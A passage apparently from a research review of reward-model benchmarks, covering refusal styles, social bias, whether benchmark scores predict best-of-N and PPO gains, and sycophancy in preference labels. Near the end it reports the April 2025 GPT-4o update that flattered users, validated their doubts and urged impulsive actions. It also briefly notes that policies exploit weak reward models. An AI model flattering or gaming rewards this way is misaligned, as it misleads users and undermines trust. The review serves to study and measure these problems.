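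The origin of the items suggests that they don't test for sycophancy. Nearly all of them come from LLMBar, where the losing answer is more often than not a polished reply to a slightly different prompt, and loses because it misses the question. For example, a user might ask for reasons to rent a flat and get reasons to buy one. The user has expressed no opinion for the answer to agree with. An item about sycophancy would need something like a user who shares a business plan containing an arithmetic error and asks whether it is ready to send. Both answers would address the question, but one would praise the plan and the other would point out the error. The few pairs from MT-Bench were included because their ratings were close, which is also unrelated to flattery.

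Malik and colleagues used LLMBar's method to build the Focus domain of RewardBench 2 as an improvement on Chat Hard, and they describe Focus as a test of whether answers are on topic. The refusals that Chen and colleagues mention are in Safety. Chen and colleagues' description is one sentence in an appendix, without an example, and the same passage swaps the sizes of Safety and Reasoning. The misplacement looks like a slip in a summary, and their experiments don't depend on it.

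Chen and colleagues report that the judge JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B scores 96.6% on Chat and 60.5% on Chat Hard. The most likely explanation is that it often picks fluent answers to the wrong question. Some LLMBar pairs may involve flattery by chance, but these scores don't show whether the judge also favours answers that flatter the user.

### Whom the Safety items protect

A refusal can protect the user or someone else. In the example that Malik and colleagues print from RewardBench 2, about a homemade tattoo gun, the better answer warns of infections, scarring and disease transmission, which are risks mainly to the user and anyone the user tattoos.

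The safety categories in CoCoNot, the classification behind these items, mostly concern harm to people other than the user. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for each of four categories. A program that generates racial slurs would harm the people the slurs target. Revealing a friend's credit card details would harm the friend, and a blog post presenting global warming as an international conspiracy would mislead its readers. The user is at risk only in the fourth example, in which someone has accidentally shot themselves in the foot and wants to remove the bullet at home to avoid going to hospital. A fifth category, copyright, protects authors. Malik and colleagues report one Safety score for all of these categories, so a developer can't tell from it how well a reward model protects users in particular.

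To protect the user, a reply also has to do more than decline. Someone who asks how to remove a bullet from their foot at home needs to be persuaded to go to hospital, and may need to know how to slow the bleeding on the way. A reply that covers this is far better for the user than "I can't help with that", but either would be the correct choice when compared with instructions for home surgery. RewardBench 2 compares one refusal with three replies that comply, so it never tests whether a reward model ranks a useful refusal above a useless one. Of the general benchmarks, only RMB includes many comparisons in which both replies are harmless and one handles the situation better.

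### What RewardBench 2 leaves out

Malik and colleagues kept four of CoCoNot's contested categories out of Safety: subjective matters, underspecified requests, requests that treat the model as a person, and requests involving types of input or output that the model can't handle.

Losing the last of these matters little, but the other three bear on dimensions that the table shows as thinly covered or absent. When a request is underspecified, whether the assistant asks about the user's situation before answering affects how well the answer fits. When a user asks whether to leave a job, an assistant can give a verdict or help the user reach one, and that choice matters for the user's independent judgement. How an assistant responds to being treated as a person could matter for a lonely user over months.

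However, keeping the categories would not have filled the gap. CoCoNot's rubrics favour the more reserved answer, so the labels would have recorded one side of the disagreement without showing which answer served users better. RewardBench 2 therefore loses prompts on which the missing dimensions matter, more than a ready-made measurement of those dimensions.

### Users' reactions to five ways of refusing

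A high benchmark score could still be informative about untested qualities if reward models that do well on the tested ones also do well on the others. Zheng and colleagues examined this for styles of refusal.

They prepared neutral-sounding requests and gave each one an innocent motive and a malicious one. For example, a humorist wants classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or somebody wants jokes to turn against particular groups. GPT-4o then wrote five replies to each request:

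- a direct refusal, with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines but offers help with a safer, related topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information, leaves out anything the user could act on, and never mentions that it is holding back
- full compliance.

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant played the person making the request in eight exchanges and rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7 immediately after reading it, which gave 3,840 evaluations. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression results.

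| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

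Participants liked full compliance best, and partial compliance was clearly the most popular alternative. Motive alone explained almost none of the variation in most ratings, though it changed the effect of a refusal. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by about 0.8 points when the motive was innocent and about 2 points when it was malicious, but it was still the best-liked refusal in both cases.

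Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard score the same five kinds of reply. Two were Skywork models, two were QRM models and one came from the Tülu project. They also had GPT-4o rate the replies from −3 to 3. They used their own 45 requests and 440 from CASE-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. They presented each request without a motive, with an innocent one and with a malicious one.

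The models often ranked partial compliance as the worst way of refusing, under every condition. When the motive was malicious, several ranked direct refusal first, the reply that participants liked least. On the CASE-Bench requests, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and the Tülu model preferred full compliance whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.8 on RewardBench 2's Safety domain, so a high Safety score is evidently compatible with quite different preferences about refusals. These choices weren't necessarily dangerous, since GPT-4o had instructions to keep even the full answers within ethical standards.

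So a leaderboard position doesn't guarantee that a reward model shares users' immediate reactions. But the reward models may not be wrong where they differ from users. Partial compliance is deliberately vague and conceals the refusal, yet participants rated it about as transparent as a refusal with reasons. Some of them probably didn't notice that they had been refused. A user who leaves satisfied with a vague answer about investment risks, for example, may be worse off than one who is annoyed by an open refusal and asks somebody else. The study took no later measurements that could settle this. The participants were also acting out motives that weren't their own, in single exchanges, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that everyone stayed in role.

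### Stereotypes and benchmark rank

The general benchmarks also hardly test social bias. Such bias can hurt the user as well as other people, for instance if an assistant gives a woman narrower career advice than it would give a man. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) asked whether reward models with higher RewardBench scores are less biased. They tested 27 models, 24 of which have RewardBench scores, ranging from 47.8 to 95.0. Of those 24, 13 are dedicated reward models and 11 are DPO-trained assistants, whose implicit rewards they used as the reward scores.

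The pairs come from five existing data sets. Three of these have a labelled better answer, and they cover safe and unsafe replies, actions that follow or break a social norm, and short ethical judgements. The fourth, StereoSet, has 2,123 short contexts, each with one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The fifth, WinoGender, has sentences about occupations, and the sentences differ only in the pronoun's gender.

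The table gives the rank correlation between RewardBench score and each measure. A correlation of 1 means that the two put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For StereoSet, a positive number means that models with higher RewardBench scores tend to avoid stereotypes more. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely (p < 0.05) if there were no relationship.

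| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, norms and ethics | 0.80* | 0.48 |
| StereoSet, all items | 0.14 | 0.74* |
| StereoSet, race | 0.56* | 0.73* |
| StereoSet, religion | 0.52* | 0.70* |
| StereoSet, gender | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Higher-scoring models therefore also do better on some untested qualities, including race and religion, but not on others, such as gender. The size of a model's gender preference on WinoGender is also unrelated to its score, with a correlation of −0.09 across the 24 models. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models in the full pool significantly prefer gender-stereotyped continuations, and none significantly prefers the opposite. The strong correlation in the first row is partly due to the difference between dedicated reward models and DPO-trained assistants, since it falls to 0.48 when the assistants are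 excluded. All the numbers in the last column are rough because they come from only 13 models.

An overall bias score can hide these differences. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 prefers the stereotyped continuation in about 51% of StereoSet pairs, which looks neutral. Converted to percentages, Ghazaryan and Dönmez's figures are 64% for gender and 58% for professions, but only 43% for race and 40% for religion. Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B shows almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, yet it prefers the gender stereotype in about 67% of the StereoSet pairs, the highest rate among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail.

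### What reward models inherit

The improvement on race and religion seems to depend largely on which language model the developers started from. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez removed the average differences between model families, the correlation with RewardBench score fell to −0.06 for race and −0.01 for religion. When they left out only the four models built on Llama 3, it fell to 0.34 for race and 0.39 for religion. With so few models, correlations of that size are compatible with no relationship. On this evidence, a developer who switches to a higher-scoring reward model from the same family has little reason to expect less stereotyping.

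Experiments by Malik and colleagues give more direct evidence of inheritance. They had reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank eight language models' answers to each of 977 prompts. The reward models in each family ranked answers from that family higher than the other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by the preference data used in training.

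A reward model's scores also reflect the skills of the model it is built on. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scores 71.6 on the Math domain, while one built on the ten times larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores 69.9, although both were trained on the same comparisons. Malik and colleagues also built reward models on three successive stages of Tülu 3 8B, again using the same comparisons. The reward model from the earliest stage scored 89.8 on Safety, and the two from later stages scored 86.0 and 86.4. This drop matches the behaviour of the Tülu assistants themselves.

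The comparisons used to train a reward model still matter a great deal. With Tülu 3 8B SFT as the starting point, training on the Tülu preference data gives 74.3 on Factuality and 71.3 on Focus, while training on Skywork's gives 62.9 and 93.7. A reward model's preferences thus come partly from its labellers and partly from a language model trained before they labelled anything. These results don't establish whose opinions a reward model reflects, because stereotypes, a taste for certain prose and skill at mathematics are not opinions on contested questions. But the results make it risky to assume that a reward model reflects only the labellers' opinions.

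### The case for checkable labels

Malik and colleagues defend this narrow coverage. When a person or a language model picks the better answer, the choice reflects that judge's taste, and developers who optimise for the benchmark build that taste into their assistants. Labels based on ground truth avoid favouring particular groups' preferences. Lambert and colleagues likewise preferred checkable flaws. Anyone can check the label on a coding item by running the program, but there is no similar way to check whether one refusal is colder than another. The annotators who checked RMB's labels often disagreed with them.

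The social-bias study gives this defence some support, because several of its results change with the wording of the prompt. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored the morally acceptable action higher in 39.4% of one set of pairs under the standard template and in 99.6% once the prompt included an explicit instruction. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, but in only about 13% when the prompt included an instruction to continue the text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report these checks themselves and warn against reading the differences on the affected ethics subsets as differences in ethical judgement. A leaderboard built from such items could easily rank models by how they react to a template.

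The defence is a convincing reason to keep checkable items but a weaker reason to include nothing else. A reward model will score a cold refusal against a kind one whether or not a benchmark includes the comparison. If nobody tests it, the preference comes from the training data and the base model. Taste also enters through labels that look objective. A reader can check whether an answer declines to explain how to build a tattoo gun, but it is a value judgement that declining is better for an adult who has accepted the risk, and some users would disagree.

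Some of the missing dimensions can be checked objectively. One example is whether the pupil can classify the next triangle unaided, which is as checkable as whether 80° is more than 90°. But testing this requires giving the pupil another triangle later, and the current benchmarks collect their labels before then.

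## Does a higher benchmark score lead to a better assistant?

A higher benchmark score generally leads to a better assistant when the reward model is used for best-of-N sampling. When it is used for training, a very low score is a useful warning, but the main experiments of 2024 and 2025 found little or no further gain above a middling score. Researchers test this by using several reward models on the same policy, with all else equal, and comparing the resulting assistants. Frick and colleagues call a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but it costs too much to repeat for every candidate, so developers would like to predict the result from a benchmark score.

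*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, June 2024) compared four reward models, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, October 2024) compared ten. The papers that introduced PPE and RM-Bench, also from October 2024, include similar experiments. Malik and colleagues ran the largest such experiments in 2025 for RewardBench 2.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Use of the reward models | What counted as better |
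|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 4 | Tülu 2 13B | Best-of-N, PPO | Test scores |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | Votes by Chatbot Arena users |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Best-of-N, PPO | The score from another reward model |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 for PPO | Tülu 2 13B | Best-of-N, PPO | Test scores |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-N, 17 for PPO | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-N, PPO | Test scores |

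None of these policies has more than 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger assistants of 2026.

### Votes on nine trained assistants

Frick and colleagues picked nine popular, high-scoring reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH, and used Llama to generate 16 answers to each prompt. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each reward model and prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and an answer from a randomly drawn rank as rejected. They then used DPO to train each copy of Llama on the 8,000 pairs from its reward model.

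For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine new assistants and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, which the researchers converted into Arena scores using the Bradley-Terry model. On this scale, an assistant with a 38-point lead wins about 55% of comparisons. The RewardBench scores below come from *Think Twice* (2025), which lists five of the nine reward models.

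| Reward model used in training | RewardBench | PPE correctness | Arena score of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | – | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | – | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | – | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | – | 61 | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 61 | 1176 |
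| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 61 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the reward models clearly improved the policy, ArmoRM may have done so, and the other four, which all score above 90 on RewardBench, made no detectable difference. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which scores 87.6 on RewardBench, raised the policy's Arena score by 26 points. Across all nine models, Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench and Arena scores.

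A developer who had picked the highest-scoring of the five listed models would have gained nothing from the training. But the negative correlation doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score makes an assistant worse, because all nine reward models came from near the top of the leaderboard, where small differences may reflect contamination or tuning to the benchmark more than ability.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and those scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt rather than its average. They suggest this is because a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a later paper on evaluation, argues from such results that leaderboards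 should be designed to find shortcomings. PPE also tests whether a reward model ranks 20 language models in the same order as the voters do, but results on that test had almost no power to predict the Arena scores. In the correctness half of PPE, average accuracy predicted the scores fairly well, and maths was the most predictive subject.

These correlations are fragile. With nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many metrics before naming the best. The correctness averages in the table correlate with the Arena scores at about 0.60, but this falls to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

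Accuracy on human votes also had a built-in advantage, because the votes in the benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, such as length and formatting, the human-vote metrics predicted the adjusted scores slightly less well, while the correctness metrics did as well as before. Four of the PPE researchers also worked on the Athene models, which took the top two places. The voting was blind, so this can't have swayed the voters directly, but a replication by another group would be especially useful.

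### Picking one answer out of sixteen

The evidence is stronger for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (following instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests). For each of 113 reward models, they calculated how well Tülu would have done if it had always given the answer that the reward model scored highest. The average result across the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score.

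Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with the average result, and Math predicted results on the mathematics and programming tests especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tests, since none of the seven directly measures the skills these two domains require. IFEval and PopQA were the hardest tests to predict, but their results also had relatively low correlations with those of the other tests.

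The researchers deliberately chose a weak policy. They also tried three stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 answers to each maths problem were already correct. A reward model that picks at random will succeed 94% of the time when 15 of the 16 answers are right, but only 25% of the time when four are, which leaves much more room for a better reward model to help. The 0.87 was therefore measured in conditions where the choice of reward model matters a lot. A developer whose assistant already answers most requests correctly should expect a higher-scoring reward model to make less difference.

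Liu and colleagues found a similar trend for RM-Bench. They used reward models to choose among Tülu 2 13B's answers on HumanEval and MATH, and compared the results with those from greedy decoding, which generates a single answer by taking the most likely token at each step. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores generally brought larger improvements. They chart these results but don't give a correlation coefficient, so it's hard to say whether RM-Bench predicts best-of-N results better or worse than RewardBench 2.

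### An experiment with a known true reward

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Because nobody can observe the ground-truth reward in ordinary training, they used one model as a stand-in for it, the "golden" reward, and the other nine as imperfect proxies. Repeating this with each model as the golden one gave 90 pairings.

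For each pairing, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and answers with the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

share of improvement = [J(π_proxy) − J(π_0)] / [J(π_golden) − J(π_0)].

J is a policy's average golden reward, π_0 is the starting policy, and the other two are the policies trained on the proxy and on the golden reward itself. Suppose the starting policy averages 0.5, training on the golden reward raises this to 2.5, and training on the proxy raises it to 1.7. The gain from training on the proxy is then 1.2, which is 60% of the 2.0 gained by training on the golden reward.

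Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as weak and stress that proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. They also ranked the policy from the most accurate proxy among the nine and averaged one divided by its rank, which gives 1 if the policy always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy.

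Accuracy on one kind of prompt was sometimes a poor predictor of the results of training on the same kind. For maths prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.61 with best-of-N but only 0.15 with PPO. The most informative test pairs for best-of-N combined a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO combined a very good answer with a middling one. The researchers attribute this to PPO changing the policy more aggressively, so that more of its answers end up near the top of the range and the reward model has to judge those correctly. Many RewardBench pairs contrast a sound answer with an obviously poor one, so on this evidence they are better suited to predicting results with best-of-N than with PPO.

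The design probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. Randomly reversed labels tend to produce scattered errors, while real reward models have consistent biases, such as scoring long answers too highly, which a policy can learn to exploit. On the other hand, Wen and colleagues ran PPO without the standard penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so a flawed reward model could do more damage than usual.

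### The plateau in PPO training

In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues found that large differences in benchmark score could disappear during PPO training. They trained two reward models at each of two sizes, one on the UltraFeedback data set alone and one on a mixture of several data sets.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-N | Average test score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
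| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

The starting policy, Tülu 2 13B, averaged 56.8, and PPO raised that average with every reward model. The reward models' RewardBench scores span almost 19 points, but the averages after PPO span only 1.2, and the highest-scoring reward model produced the lowest average. Best-of-N gains vary more, but the highest-scoring reward model ranks only third. Mathematics results also varied more, with GSM8K scores after PPO ranging from 51 to 58. The 70B UltraFeedback reward model produced the best GSM8K score, although it does not have the highest RewardBench score.

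Liu and colleagues reported a more hopeful result for RM-Bench. They took four reward models from Ivison and colleagues' Tülu 2.5 series and compared their benchmark scores with the performance of the PPO policies trained with them, in mathematics, programming and safety. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51). These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, which suggests that the analysis counted each reward model three times, once per subject. The researchers also used RM-Bench's hard comparisons for mathematics and safety but its normal ones for programming. They give reasons for this choice, but they could have chosen the combination that favoured RM-Bench.

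Liu and colleagues found a clearer pattern for style. Reward models that did better on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, produced policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. This claim is narrower than one about overall quality, and more believable because the benchmark was built to measure whether style sways a reward model. It is still based on four reward models, and Liu and colleagues warn that their correlations may not hold for other base models, algorithms or settings.

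Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on nine tests. The starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1. Tülu 3 8B DPO, which was trained from the same policy on the same preference data as many of the reward models, averaged 60.3. The table groups their published results and gives each group's score range.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | After best-of-N | After PPO |
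|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 76.2–85.9 | 65.9–69.1 | 59.5–63.5 | 57.5–61.6 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 21.9–67.9 | 33.1–56.4 | 36.2–62.2 | 40.0–54.5 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 88.6–89.3 | 70.1–71.2 | 63.2–63.5 | 63.7–64.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
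| Built on Tülu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 87.1–88.3 | 66.1–67.3 | 61.0–61.1 | 59.3–59.5 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very bad reward models make the policy worse. The worst one, with a RewardBench 2 score of 6.1, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But the nine reward models in the first row all produced policies that score near the DPO baseline, although their own benchmark scores span almost 19 points. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scores only 55.5 on the benchmark, while the highest-scoring reward model in the row produced a policy at 59.8.

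Part of this levelling-off may come from how the researchers chose the results. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, over a range of settings. This could hide that some reward models need more careful tuning than others. A developer who can afford only one run might see larger differences between reward models.

### Reward models from another lineage

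The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17, and they also lead on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE's correctness half. They have the highest best-of-N scores in the table too. In PPO training, however, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, and the one with the highest best-of-N score ranked third from last. The nine matched models improved the policy by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

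The training data don't explain this. One of the three was trained only on the Tülu preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as two reward models built on Tülu. It scores about ten points higher than they do on RewardBench 2 (69.5 against 60.0 and 58.9), but its policy reached 56.4, while theirs reached 59.5 and 60.3. The gap between the policies remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker penalty on drift. The clearest difference between the reward models is the language model each started from, and Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage.

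Two models can share a base model and still count as different lineages here. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The experiment establishes the pattern but not its cause, and it covers only one policy and one other lineage. It included only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, because mixing tokenization methods is complicated to implement, so it doesn't show what happens with more distantly related models.

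The two models trained only on Skywork data show a smaller drop. Malik and colleagues attribute it to mismatched prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tülu preference data. That is plausible, but the Skywork data also differ in answers and labels, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Combining both data sets removed the drop. A reward model built on Tülu 3 8B SFT and trained on the combination gave 60.4.

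Shared lineage doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the PPE experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the same lineage as the policy it trained but didn't improve it, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, did. That experiment used DPO, in which the reward model only ranks answers the policy has already written. In PPO the size of the scores also matters, so a mismatch in lineage could well do more damage. These two studies alone can't show whether it does, because their policies, prompts and measures of success also differ.

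### Why a high correlation may not help with the final choice

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from the range of reward models they compared. In the PPO experiment, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models. It drops to about −0.72 without the three models trained on reversed labels, which no developer would use. That negative correlation mostly reflects the mismatched models. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is about −0.26, which with so few models is compatible with no relationship.

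Across the same 17 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results is more robust. It falls from about 0.91 to about 0.65 when the three weak models are removed, so a model with a higher score still tends to give better best-of-N results, but there is considerable uncertainty about which of any two models will do better.

A standard formula gives a sense of what happens to a correlation when a developer looks only at a shortlist. If r is the correlation over the full range, and u is the spread of benchmark scores on the shortlist divided by their spread over the full range, the correlation on the shortlist is

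r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the scores on the shortlist are a quarter as spread out as those of the 113 reward models, the correlation falls from 0.87 to about 0.40, and differences in benchmark score account for only about 16% of the variation in results (0.40²). This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout, which is only roughly true here. Even so, it shows why the 0.87 can be correct but of little help in choosing between models that score 76.7 and 75.3.

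The same reasoning makes the negative result for RewardBench less surprising. Frick and colleagues tested only strong reward models because these are the hardest to tell apart, and they are also the ones developers choose between. If they had included a few reward models with reversed labels, RewardBench would very likely have shown a positive correlation, but it would have been no more useful for choosing the best one.

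### What counted as a better assistant

Most of these studies define a better assistant as one that scores higher on tests. Nearly all of the seven tests behind the 0.87 figure check for right answers or instruction following, as does most of RewardBench 2. The result is still useful, because the prompts are different and the reward model has to judge new answers. But it links one set of checkable tasks to another, so it can't establish that a high-scoring reward model also improves advice about a career or a relationship, which the tests barely cover, if at all.

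Frick and colleagues used votes that people cast right after reading the answers, so the Arena score measures immediate satisfaction. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, "better" means only that another reward model gives a higher score.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether an assistant has improved. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B directly on 2024 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. Its average on instruction-following tests rose from 44.2 to 50.7, but its safety average fell from 91.8 to 58.1 and its overall average from 56.8 to 51.5. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

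*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a further problem with judging assistants by votes. The reward model learns to predict human approval, and researchers also use human approval to check the result, so the same mistake can pass both stages. If labellers prefer the answer that praises the flawed business plan in the earlier example, the policy learns to praise, and the voters who test the new assistant may like it for the same reason. The reward model would then score well on the benchmark and the assistant would win votes, even if the error later cost the user money.

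None of the five studies followed users over time. The Chatbot Arena votes come closest to measuring benefit to real people, but the collection ended after six days, with no follow-up with earlier voters.

### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a reasonable guide for picking a finished reward model for best-of-N. But for PPO and similar algorithms, they advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model, meaning its data and training method, and apply it in their own setup. For example, someone training a policy from Tülu 3 8B SFT would also start the reward model from Tülu and include prompts like those used in PPO in its training data.

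Their results show that the model a reward model starts from can matter a lot. When reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and were trained on the combined Skywork and Tülu data, the resulting policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. With the same data, learning rate and number of passes, a reward model started from Tülu 3 8B SFT gave a policy that scored 60.4, even though the reward model scored about four points lower on RewardBench 2.

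A developer who follows this advice must train a new reward model instead of downloading one. Even when the lineage and prompts match, the developer can't use the scores to pick the best recipe, at least above about 50 on RewardBench 2. A reward model trained on the Tülu data alone, with a high learning rate, scored 55.5 but gave a slightly better policy than one trained on the combined data, which scored 68.0 (the policies scored 60.7 and 60.4). A developer choosing between two such recipes still has to train a policy with each and compare the results.

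## Do preference labels reward answers that work against the user later?

Some preference labels do reward such answers. People who rate answers as soon as they read them tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, and experiments on personal conflicts show that such agreement can leave people more certain that they are right and less willing to make amends. This preference is small on average, though, and varies a lot between groups of labellers. In the few language models that researchers have traced through each stage of training, most of the sycophancy was present before any preference training.

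Much of the suspicion of preference labels goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which documented sycophancy in five assistants and looked for its cause in preference data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the 2023 paper found that labellers were more likely to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 paper also found that people and preference models (reward models trained on comparisons) often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

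### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It later said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

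Users' approval also helped the update pass testing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item about the withdrawal, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but that OpenAI launched it after good results in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warned of this combination in 2023.

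OpenAI was diagnosing its own mistake, and its explanation doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. In that explanation, the older signal had restrained the behaviour that the newer one encouraged, which is a reason not to treat all reward signals alike.

### Disempowerment potential in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

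A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment options and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

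| Kind of potential | What creates it | Moderate example | Severe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could distort what the user believes | It validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | The user asks to be told whether they are a good person | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance |
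| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve values | The user regularly asks what to do about significant matters | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard for a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating would meet it whether the human chose "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

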